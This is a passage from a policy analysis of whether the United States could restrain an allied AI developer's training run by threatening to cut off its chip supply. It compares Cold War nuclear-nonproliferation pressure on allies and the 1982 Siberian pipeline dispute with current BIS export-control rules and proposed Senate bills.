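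Miller's study is still the best statistical evidence that a threat to withhold support can restrain a friendly country. But the threat he studied was based on laws that applied to every country for years, and a government could read them before it spent any money. An allied AI developer has no comparable way to find out which training runs would make it lose its chips.

He also argues that punishment after a programme has begun works mainly when it comes as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress acted and did not expect sanctions, so the pressure changed their calculations. The first ally to face a chip threat over a training run would probably be surprised too. Later allies would have planned for the threat, and those that went ahead anyway would be harder to stop.

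### What happens when governments make threats openly

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a wider dataset that includes threats governments never carried out. Its 1,412 cases come mostly from press archives and reference works. The sender imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened to in the other 567. The target gave way, wholly or partly, in 37.5 per cent of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, the figure rises to 56 per cent, or 576 cases. Of those successes, 262 (45 per cent) came before any sanctions took effect, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss them.

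Separate success rates, 262 out of 567 for threats and 314 out of 845 for sanctions, would overstate how well threats work, because a threat that fails and is then carried out is counted as a sanction. The cases also vary widely. Almost half are purely trade disputes, and 71 come from a single American campaign to make members of the International Criminal Court sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution.

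The dataset leaves out most of the successes that interest Miller. It counts a standing law as a threat only against countries that break it, since otherwise every country that obeyed the law would count as a success for American pressure. It also omits private warnings unless the press or later research uncovered them.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used an earlier version of the data, covering 1971 to 2000, to find out which threats succeed. Previous studies had contradicted one another, partly because they tested different explanations. Bapat and colleagues ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors from the literature, 262,143 in all. Two factors predicted success at both the threat and sanctions stages, whatever else was in the model: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. *Success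 of economic sanctions threats* (2021) also found that threats work much better when the economic cost to the target is high.

Whether the two countries were allies made no systematic difference. That counts somewhat against Drezner's expectation that allies yield more readily, although a yes-or-no measure of alliance is a crude test of his theory. The cost to the sender had no consistent effect either. Several weaker patterns would matter for a chip threat. Threats tended to do worse if they involved restrictions on exports, covered several issues at once or targeted a democracy, and better if the sender also offered a reward. An American threat to block chips for a laboratory in a democratic ally during a tariff dispute would have all three disadvantages. The United States could make up for them only by threatening a very large loss, and perhaps by also offering a reward.

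Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) found that targets of American threats from 1971 to 2000 were less likely to give way if Washington had recently backed down against another country that resisted, and more likely to if it had recently imposed sanctions on such a country. T. Clifton Morgan, who led work on the dataset, told The New York Times (2022) that sanctions that miss their goal can still make the next threat more credible. Peterson's evidence is only a correlation, since a government that has just backed down may also choose different targets for its next threats. It still suggests that an ally would look at how Washington had treated other countries if there were no earlier threat over a training run to go by.

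### West Germany, 1954 to 1969

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the agreements that let it rearm and join NATO. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 the West German government discussed joint production with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after he came to power in France.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argued that West Germany did not build a nuclear bomb because Washington both protected it and threatened to withdraw that protection. The usual explanation is that protection alone was enough because it made a national bomb unnecessary. But an ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will still be there in 20 years, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and its own weapons. To stop it, the protector must threaten to leave if the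 ally builds them and promise to stay if it does not. Gerzhoy expected this to work only against allies that depended on the protector militarily, as West Germany plainly did with the Soviet army across its border.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found the case convincing. He thought it helped explain a puzzle in Gerzhoy's figures, which show that 12 of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and had a treaty guarantee and physical access to American nuclear weapons, but was still interested in having its own.

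Gerzhoy thought the Germans had been reassured mainly by troops and consultation over strategy, but Miller was less sure. German interest in nuclear weapons revived after the Johnson administration gave up the Multilateral Force, a plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships under joint NATO control. The Germans therefore seem to have required some share in control of the weapons as well. Miller also asked why West Germany had not foreseen the pressure and avoided it. He tentatively suggested that Washington had no reputation for stopping its friends' nuclear programmes until the 1970s.

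Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, doubts that American pressure deserves so much credit. He questions how a threat of abandonment could remove an ally's desire for the bomb when fear of abandonment is the reason for that desire. He argues that such threats can make matters worse, and that a protector does better to use the ally's economic and technological dependence on it. Gerzhoy's answer is that a promise to stay accompanies the threat, but the ally's government has to believe that promise just after being threatened with abandonment. If Gerzhoy is right, threats to withhold AI chips lack the threat of abandonment that moved West Germany, whereas on Lanoszka's account they are the more useful kind of pressure.

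West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969. It agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons but kept the right to enrich uranium and to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two technologies that make a bomb possible. An AI laboratory that cancelled a training run but kept its chips, staff and data centre would be making a similar concession, because it could start again much faster than a newcomer could.

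### South Korea in the 1970s

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, who doubted that the other would stay, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would separate plutonium from used fuel, and negotiated with Canada for a research reactor. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Western governments began to examine such sales more closely.

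American diplomats pressed Seoul to cancel the French plant. In the short term, Washington could hold back the export loans that South Korea needed for its second nuclear power station. Officials also warned that the whole relationship was at risk, and South Korea depended on that relationship for its defence against North Korea. In return for cancellation, they offered continued help with civilian nuclear power. Canada also applied pressure over the research reactor, and France did not insist on keeping its contract. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French plant in January 1976.

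Washington had several advantages that it might lack in a dispute over AI. The plant had not yet been built, so South Korea gave up only a plan. The loans mattered to an ambitious programme of civilian power stations, which had public value and could go ahead without the plant. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues more generally that civilian nuclear programmes attract monitoring and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. An ally that uses American chips widely could be exposed in the same way if Washington threatened to cut off more than the laboratory's supply.

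The matter remained unsettled after the concession. Jimmy Carter campaigned for president on a promise to withdraw the remaining ground troops, and American officials soon had new worries about South Korean weapons work. In a 1977 meeting that Lanoszka describes, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States could solve the problem by giving his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. The American ambassador was astonished, because South Korea already had that protection, along with American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but breaches of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

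Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to deter an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to remove it later, and that South Korea's early stage of development made it an unusually easy target. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, draws a different lesson from South Korea and West Germany, arguing that a protector must combine threats with reassurance because either alone encourages the ally to keep working in secret while it enjoys the protection. The ambassador's story suggests how hard reassurance can be, since the US government thought it had given a guarantee that an expert on the other side did not know existed.

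Taiwan, the other Asian case in Miller's article, shows why compliance is a poor measure of whether a target believed a threat. Taiwan gave up its programme under American pressure, but only after continuing through earlier warnings. Miller's theory would suggest that it had not taken those warnings seriously. Macdonald suggests instead that Taiwan may have expected the United States to abandon it whatever it did, or thought it could keep the work hidden. A sender that misreads the reason for defiance may respond with a stronger threat when the target wanted a better promise of support, or when the problem was that nobody could check whether the work had stopped.

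### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1982

The closest precedent in export-control law concerns a pipeline of more than 4,000 kilometres built to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In the early 1980s West European companies were helping the Soviet Union build it, and European banks lent much of the money. The compressors that pushed the gas along the line ran on turbines designed by the American company General Electric, which also made the turbines' rotors.

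After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blocked American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric had already delivered some rotors to European turbine makers, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique held a licence to make more. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The United States now claimed the authority to forbid a French or British factory from shipping its own products to a customer with a signed contract.

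The allied governments refused to accept this. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid several companies from obeying the American ban, and West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts. A court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of another American company to fulfil its order. Each company then had conflicting orders from two governments, and the government with local police and courts prevailed.

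Washington carried out its threat. As the goods left, the Commerce Department cut off Dresser France and other suppliers from American exports, though it soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment. The allies still did not stop the deliveries. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies had agreed to study a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied being party to any such agreement. Siberian gas reached Western Europe through the new line in 1984.

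The dispute shows that a credible threat can fail even when it is carried out. This one failed partly for reasons particular to the time. Washington was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, which suited American farmers, so the Europeans felt they were being told to make sacrifices that Americans had refused to make. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, publicly objected to breaking existing contracts.

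Other reasons apply more directly to chips. The American parts that mattered most were already in Europe or could be made there, and the penalty fell on a few companies whose governments were ready to defend them. AI chips are much harder to replace than turbine rotors, since no European company is licensed to make Nvidia's. An allied government cannot order a factory in Taiwan to deliver chips the way France could order a factory on its own soil to deliver. But it could order a laboratory or data centre in its territory to ignore American conditions on chips already delivered.

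### What separates the threats that worked

| | West Germany, 1954–69 | South Korea, 1974–76 | Western Europe, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American demand | No national nuclear weapons | Cancel a plutonium plant | Break contracts with the Soviet Union |
| What Washington could withhold | Troops and nuclear protection | Reactor loans and, by implication, protection | American parts and technology for certain companies |
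| Other governments | The Soviet Union and most NATO members also opposed a German bomb | Canada added pressure; France let the sale go | The main European allies resisted together |
| Offer in return | Continued protection and a voice in nuclear planning | Civilian nuclear help and a continued alliance | Very little before the November settlement |
| Result | Joined the NPT but kept key technologies | Cancelled the plant; suspicions returned | Companies delivered and Washington retreated |

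West Germany and South Korea relied on the United States for their survival. The European governments of 1982 did too, because they still faced the Soviet army, but Washington did not threaten to withdraw its troops over the Soviet gas pipeline. A threat's effect therefore depends on which part of an ally's dependence the threatening country is willing to use. An ally may need American chips, intelligence and soldiers but still judge that it risks losing only the chips for one laboratory.

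Unity among the allies may have mattered as much. South Korea faced the United States alone, and its other suppliers were also moving towards the American position. In 1982 four large European economies resisted together, and punishing all their companies would have damaged the alliance that the sanctions were supposed to strengthen. A threat against a laboratory in one small ally would at first be more like the South Korean case, but it could become more like 1982 if neighbouring governments thought the same demand would apply to their own laboratories.

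A demand is easier for an ally to accept before it has spent money on a project and told its voters about it. On paper, declining to sell turbines to a third country is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon, yet the allies refused to do it. The contracts were already signed, jobs depended on them, and the governments thought the pipeline was good policy. South Korea's plant was still only a plan, and the government could not easily defend it in public.

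These three cases are too few to show which difference was decisive, because the pipeline case differs from the other two in dependence, timing, unity and the offer. Britain and France were also American allies and built the bomb, so the nuclear successes should not be given too much weight. In his review of Miller's book, Andrew Coe suggests that American offers failed to move France because it expected to receive the benefits whether or not it stopped.

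### How far the nuclear analogy carries over to AI

When the United States threatened allies over their nuclear programmes, it could use the whole alliance as leverage. Even when the immediate penalty was the loss of a loan, the ally could imagine troops leaving next. A threat to withhold chips carries less leverage unless Washington links it to defence, and Washington would need a strong reason to risk a military alliance over a company's training run. It might have one if American officials came to believe that the run could produce something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. Otherwise, the 1982 case is probably a better guide to what they would be willing to withhold.

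American pressure in the nuclear campaign also looked less like self-interest because most governments had agreed by the 1970s, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that no further countries should acquire the bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty made sanctions easier to justify, especially when many countries imposed them together. Coe adds that the Soviet Union helped to enforce the policy because neither superpower wanted the other's friends to have nuclear weapons. No treaty forbids a large training run. An ally told to stop one could answer that American companies were doing the same thing, and it would get more sympathy abroad than a country caught building a bomb.

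The United States kept its own nuclear weapons while asking its allies to do without them, which shows that an unequal demand can succeed. But it offered to protect those allies with its weapons as a substitute for having their own. A similar offer for AI would be reliable access to the best American models, on terms that Washington could not easily change. This might persuade a government that wanted the benefits of the technology, but it would do little to persuade one that wanted its own AI industry, or a laboratory whose investors expected to sell the model.

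Prohibited activity is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. A bomb is easy to recognise, but a bomb programme shares much of its equipment with civilian nuclear power. Washington dealt with this in South Korea by opposing the reprocessing plant itself, whatever purpose Seoul gave for it. Washington was not consistent, since Japan and West Germany kept technologies that South Korea had to give up. The AI equivalent would be a limit on the size of a chip cluster, but a large cluster is an ordinary commercial asset that serves customers all day, and the same machines can switch from serving a model to training one.

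The greatest difference between the nuclear disputes and a threat over an AI training run may be the time available. Washington pressed South Korea for about two years before the plant was cancelled, and the German dispute lasted, on and off, for 15 years. Both sides had time to test each other's promises, change governments and try again. A threat to an AI laboratory that took that long to work would take effect after the model had been trained. The nuclear record is therefore more useful for judging whether threats can place a lasting limit on an ally's AI programme than whether they can stop one particular run.

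### Whether the leverage has lasted

Some scholars think Washington could not repeat its Cold War successes even in stopping allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American policy rested on material power, agreement at home and legitimacy abroad, and that all three are weakening. By one index of the resources needed to fight a conventional war, the American share of world power fell from above 20 per cent in the 1960s to 13 per cent in 2016. China's share rose from 11 to 23 per cent between 1989 and 2016.

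A country that dislikes American conditions on nuclear reactors can often buy from another supplier. Of 33 foreign-built reactors on which work had started since 2000, American companies supplied four, and Chinese and Russian companies supplied 19. In negotiations in 2014, Washington had to accept a non-binding statement that Vietnam did not intend to enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions.

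The United States now has to offer more for restraint from allies as well. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, it promised South Korea more consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments of American forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as Washington giving more for a commitment it already had. Korda similarly argues that allies in general trust American protection less and depend on it less, so both reassurance and threats have less effect. Sarkar's account suggests that the weakness began much earlier. She argues that by the 1970s the United States already needed West European and Japanese help to manage the world economy, which limited how hard it could press them.

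In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller wrote that the United States had at first struggled to make its threats believable, but now struggled to convince countries that compliance would bring relief. Iraq remained under sanctions after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, and the United States later invaded it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow its leader. Iraq and Libya were adversaries, and an ally need not fear an invasion, but it may still notice that a change of president can undo a bargain. Among other remedies, Miller suggested giving Congress a vote on such deals, so that both political parties have a stake in them, and making the promised benefits quick and substantial.

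The decline in American nuclear leverage applies only partly to AI. American companies lost their lead in reactors as that market became competitive, but they still dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, so Washington has a stronger hold over an ally's data centres today than over its power stations. This advantage does not solve the political problem, because Anderson and colleagues' point about divisions at home applies as much to a promise about chips as to one about reactors.

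## Legal texts: what the rules permit and whom they exempt

In the 1970s Congress set penalties for countries that sought nuclear weapons, but it has set none for an allied developer that starts a large training run. An official would have to use general export-control powers to cut off the developer's supply of chips. The exemptions BIS has written for allies give some evidence of how it might use those powers, but they protect allies less than they appear to.

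### The powers Congress has given

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), quotes the Act's aim of restricting items that would add significantly to the "military potential of any other country" and so harm American security. That wording does not exclude allies. The Act also permits controls that significantly further American foreign policy, a purpose broad enough to cover most serious disputes over a training run.

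Other passages in the Act favour restraint. Under them, controls should focus on technologies that could pose a serious threat, BIS should keep assessing how controls affect American technological leadership, and its rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". A chipmaker could cite these passages to challenge an order to stop selling to a friendly country, but the challenge would probably fail in court. The Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to consult the public before issuing rules and lets judges overturn unreasonable ones. The chipmaker could still argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

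BIS can change its regulations quickly. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that in January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a rule that took effect on publication. An is-informed letter is faster still because it needs no public rule. In August 2022 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. In April 2025 they did the same for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Both requirements took effect immediately. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also came in a letter.

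However, BIS needs a ground for such a letter. The regulations let BIS send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a use or user they already restrict, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. The November 2026 rule added another ground, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a power to tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items. The National Law Review ties this power to the risk that chips will end up in data centres serving restricted customers, mainly Chinese ones.

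The size of an ally's model is not in itself one of these grounds. To block the laboratory in the invented case by letter, BIS would need a more specific argument, perhaps that the laboratory's chips would end up serving Chinese companies or that its model would help someone build a biological weapon. Officials who were seriously worried about the run might well have such an argument, and judges would have little scope to question it. Without one, BIS would need a public rule, which the ally and the chipmakers could oppose.

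American suppliers would almost certainly obey. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS about $252 million for sending $126 million of machinery to China through South Korea without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows.

Foreign companies also have reason to comply. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for selling sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Bosch had made the goods outside the United States, and they came under American law only through the foreign direct product rule. Bosch reported the violations itself, which suggests that allied companies now treat these rules as binding in ordinary business. But no government is known to have told Bosch to ignore the American rule, and companies might behave differently if their own governments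 told them to disobey. European companies defied Washington over the Siberian pipeline in 1982 when their governments ordered them to deliver.

The law is least certain for rented computing. For years BIS advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill has not become law, but BIS claims part of the same power in the November rule. It argues that a foreign data centre makes a new "transfer" of its chips when it starts using them for restricted customers. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act supports everything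 in the rule. In August a Baker McKenzie lawyer had called it "widely acknowledged" that Commerce could not regulate remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

BIS's theory would help even less against an allied laboratory that rents chips inside the United States, since those chips never leave the country. Closing a cloud account, the fastest penalty, therefore has the weakest basis in export-control law, while refusing new chips has the firmest but would take months to hurt the laboratory. But officials could also ask an American cloud company to close the account, and it might agree without waiting for a legal ruling.

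### How the Diffusion Rule ranked America's friends

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule is BIS's most detailed statement about which countries it trusts with AI chips. BIS argued that any export of advanced AI carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally with strong controls, and that the risk is probably greatest at the frontier. It therefore required a licence to export the best chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions.

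Eighteen places received the widest exception: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company based in one of them could buy chips without an individual licence after signing a single certificate. If it did need a licence, BIS would presume approval. China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial.

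All other countries were in the middle group, which included Israel and two NATO members, Poland and Romania, as Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* reported in January 2025. BIS set this group's limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rule's exception for small orders was 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. Yair Geva, an Israeli lawyer quoted in Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*, also put it at about 1,700 advanced chips.

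Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP in total by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and twice that if its government gave security assurances. A company that passed a demanding application process had a separate and larger limit in each country. That limit began at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025, then rose to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

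BIS set the company limits to keep each cluster about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need. Companies in these countries could then develop any model short of the frontier. They could not easily make up the difference by renting. Buyers in the 18 favoured places had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not rent these companies enough computing to train a model as advanced as those whose weights the rule controlled.

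The middle tier is the closest BIS has come to limiting friendly countries' training runs by regulation. A Polish company would have had to stay about a year behind the leaders, however careful it was. BIS's stated reason was the risk that chips or models would reach China, and it did not threaten any particular run. But the tier shows that an American administration was willing, at least on paper, to keep a treaty ally's developers behind the frontier.

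The rule controlled model weights but still let people abroad use closed models over the internet. BIS described this access as a way for the rest of the world to keep benefiting from the models. The next administration restricted that kind of access in June 2026.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the rule never had any practical effect. On 12 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Chipmakers and several allies had objected to it. The formal rescission took another 18 months, and in the meantime the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that nobody enforced. This caused doubt about which older controls survived, so BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming one of them. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS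 confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), that control is the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries.

### What the rule of 19 November 2026 requires

The new rule replaced the tiers with a narrower test based on a data centre's customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another restricted country. That limit equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. News reports rounded this to 750, including The Vanguard USA (2026), which cited TechCrunch. The limit is about 330 for Nvidia's newer, faster chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

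The limit covers what a data centre provides to restricted customers, not what it uses itself or sells to others. An allied laboratory with 100,000 chips could rent the equivalent of 750 H100s to a Chinese company before anyone needed a licence, and could use the rest as it liked. A supplier cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, because BIS counts them together. If a data centre cannot or will not give details of its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

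The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as more likely than most to let chips reach restricted users. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now need licences, up from about 40. Close security ties with the United States do not guarantee an exemption, since the rule covers Thailand, a treaty ally, and Singapore, a close security partner.

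Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building data centres in Thailand while a Thai developer waits for a licence from BIS. BIS could take the same approach in a country with a frontier laboratory, cutting off the laboratory while American cloud companies there kept buying chips. The cutoff would then cost American chipmakers less, and the laboratory might come to depend on renting computing power from those cloud companies.

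By contrast, in July 2026 BIS placed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in Country Group A:5, a list of countries that receive favourable treatment, citing its help to American security interests. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to invest in American data centres. Despite this status, most advanced chips sent to the UAE still need a licence, though BIS presumes approval. The UAE government and approved companies can receive the chips without one.

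An ally that designed its own AI chips would still be subject to BIS controls, because it would probably have them made in Taiwan with American technology. Under the November rule, the factories that make and package such chips need a licence to ship them unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers based in Taiwan or in either of two groups of favoured countries may qualify as "authorized". Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers need individual approval, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without it. BIS (2026) explained in an April rule that designers must apply to it for approved status.

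An ordinary buyer in Britain or France needs no individual licence to buy chips for its own training runs, and the rule does not limit how many it can have. Its supplier must check who will use the chips and warn the buyer in writing that serving restricted companies above the limit later would need BIS's permission. Katten confirms that projects in Europe may keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. The same applies to Japan and South Korea, because they are not among the countries that need a licence.

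| Buyer's location | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Japan, South Korea | No individual licence after a certificate | No individual licence for ordinary use |
| Poland, Romania | Licence for large orders, with quotas | No individual licence for ordinary use |
| Singapore, Thailand | Licence for large orders, with quotas | Licence, unless the recipient is American |
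| UAE | Licence for large orders, with quotas | Licence with presumed approval; none for approved recipients |
| China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, except for some weaker chips |

The Diffusion Rule named the closest allies and gave them their own exception. They can now buy freely because no licence requirement covers them, which is more convenient, but they have lost their written status. If BIS imposed a licence requirement, they would no longer have that exception to reduce its effect.

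### Whether an exemption is a promise

The exemptions suggest that the rules are not aimed at allied developers. Two administrations with very different policies on AI exports let Britain, France, Japan and South Korea buy American chips almost freely. The Biden administration went further than it needed to by naming these countries and presuming approval. Their developers are also good customers of American chipmakers, and their governments help to enforce controls on China, so BIS has lasting reasons not to restrict them.

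But officials wrote both rules mainly with China in mind. To exempt Britain, BIS had to judge that British companies would not pass chips on to restricted users, but it did not have to decide whether a British laboratory could train any model it wanted. An administration could stand by that judgement and still object to a particular training run. The exemptions are therefore good evidence of how the United States treats normal trade with allies, but weak evidence of how it would act in an emergency.

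BIS's regulations also allow it to revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. In August 2025 it ended an arrangement that had let a few foreign chipmakers send American equipment to their factories in China without individual licences. The companies had 120 days to obtain licences, and BIS said it would grant none for expansion or upgrades. The main companies affected, Samsung and SK Hynix, are from South Korea, one of the 18 places the Diffusion Rule had favoured seven months earlier. The decision shows that an allied company can lose a valuable exemption within months, but because it concerned factories in China, it doesn't show that BIS would stop chips going to South Korea itself.

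A rule gives limited protection even if its wording stays the same. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and many companies thought it did not cover renting computing from a data centre outside China. In November 2026 BIS announced that the phrase had always covered chips bought mainly for a Chinese company's remote use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this turned some past business into violations, and BIS encouraged companies to report themselves.

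For one exceptional training run, this discretion is better evidence than the exemptions. An allied government would be unwise to dismiss a threat on the ground that BIS lacks the power to carry it out or has always treated allies well. In the earlier model, the law does little to reduce p, the chance of a cutoff if the ally continues. It also does little to reduce q, the chance of a cutoff if the ally stops, because BIS can easily remove an exemption.

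Because officials have discretion, an ally may also expect that a cutoff would not last. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule three days before companies had to comply, and Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that the Commerce Department withdrew its draft of another worldwide licensing plan in March 2026. An ally with the support of powerful American chipmakers could reasonably hope to have a threat withdrawn too.

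It might also doubt that the official making the threat spoke for the whole government. BIS's announcement of the November rule credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the administration. The week before, the Treasury Secretary had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing. Departments that can disagree for months over a suspected smuggler could also disagree over a laboratory in an allied country.

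### Bills aimed at AI development abroad

Two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than BIS has. S. 4214, the moratorium bill of March 2026, would ban exports to countries without "comparable" laws from the day of enactment. The ban would cover hardware for running AI models at scale as well as for training them, and extend to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

The domestic laws the bill describes go well beyond safety. They would require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise household electricity bills or receive subsidies, and local communities could reject them. No close ally appears to have a comparable set of laws, and several subsidise data centres. If Congress passed the bill now, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea would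 probably all lose their supply of AI chips at once.

The bill is a poor tool for stopping a particular run. The ban would depend on a country's laws, not on what its laboratories were training, so it would cut off chips to careful and reckless laboratories alike. An ally that passed the required laws could keep buying chips and train a model of any size, as long as its own regulator later approved the product for release.

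The other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes closer to restraining foreign training. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a new AI department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar does not describe an automatic export cutoff, so the executive would still decide whether to threaten an ally.

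The bill's definition of superintelligence would include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as an ability to deceive people or help design weapons. By Schelling's standard, such abilities are an awkward basis for a threat, because a laboratory may not know whether its model will have them until it has trained it, and an ally could sincerely deny that its planned run broke the rule.

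Neither bill is likely to become law soon. The Senate referred S. 4214 to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the superintelligence ban in September 2026, the Associated Press wrote that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times). That week President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

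Some other Senate proposals would pressure allies for a different purpose. One would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to Global News. It does not cover the AI models those allies train.

### Whether a mandatory law would be more believable

Schelling's theory and Miller's nuclear research suggest that a mandatory law would make the threat more believable. But the nuclear laws let presidents make exceptions, as Carter did for India. S. 4214 has no waiver, so on paper it should be harder to escape.

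The word "comparable" would still leave room for discretion, because British and Japanese laws would never match American ones exactly and the bill does not specify who would judge them or how close they must be. A Commerce Secretary could find an ally's laws comparable in order to spare it, or cite a missing clause on union jobs in order to punish it.

The executive may also decline to enforce a mandatory law. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell its American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then postponed enforcement for about a year while he arranged a sale. Allied governments will have noticed, so a statute would raise their estimate of p, but probably not to certainty, and by less under a president who disliked the statute.

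Passing a law also takes time and happens in public, so the ally gets a warning that it would not get from a letter to a chipmaker. Suppose that a statute raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example, with q still at 0.1 and the loss from a cutoff, C, at 40. The threat becomes much stronger, as (p − q) × C rises from 16 to 28. But if the ally spends the year of debate buying chips and halves C to 20, the value is only 14, slightly less than the 16 under the discretionary threat.

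A law could do more to assure an ally that compliance would protect its chip supply, because the ally would know what it had to do and a new president could not add requirements without Congress. Under S. 4214 alone, however, BIS would keep all its existing powers and could still refuse chips to a country that had passed every required law. A statute that forbade a cutoff as long as the ally complied would protect it better, but neither bill is known to include such a guarantee, and any administration would be reluctant to give up that discretion.

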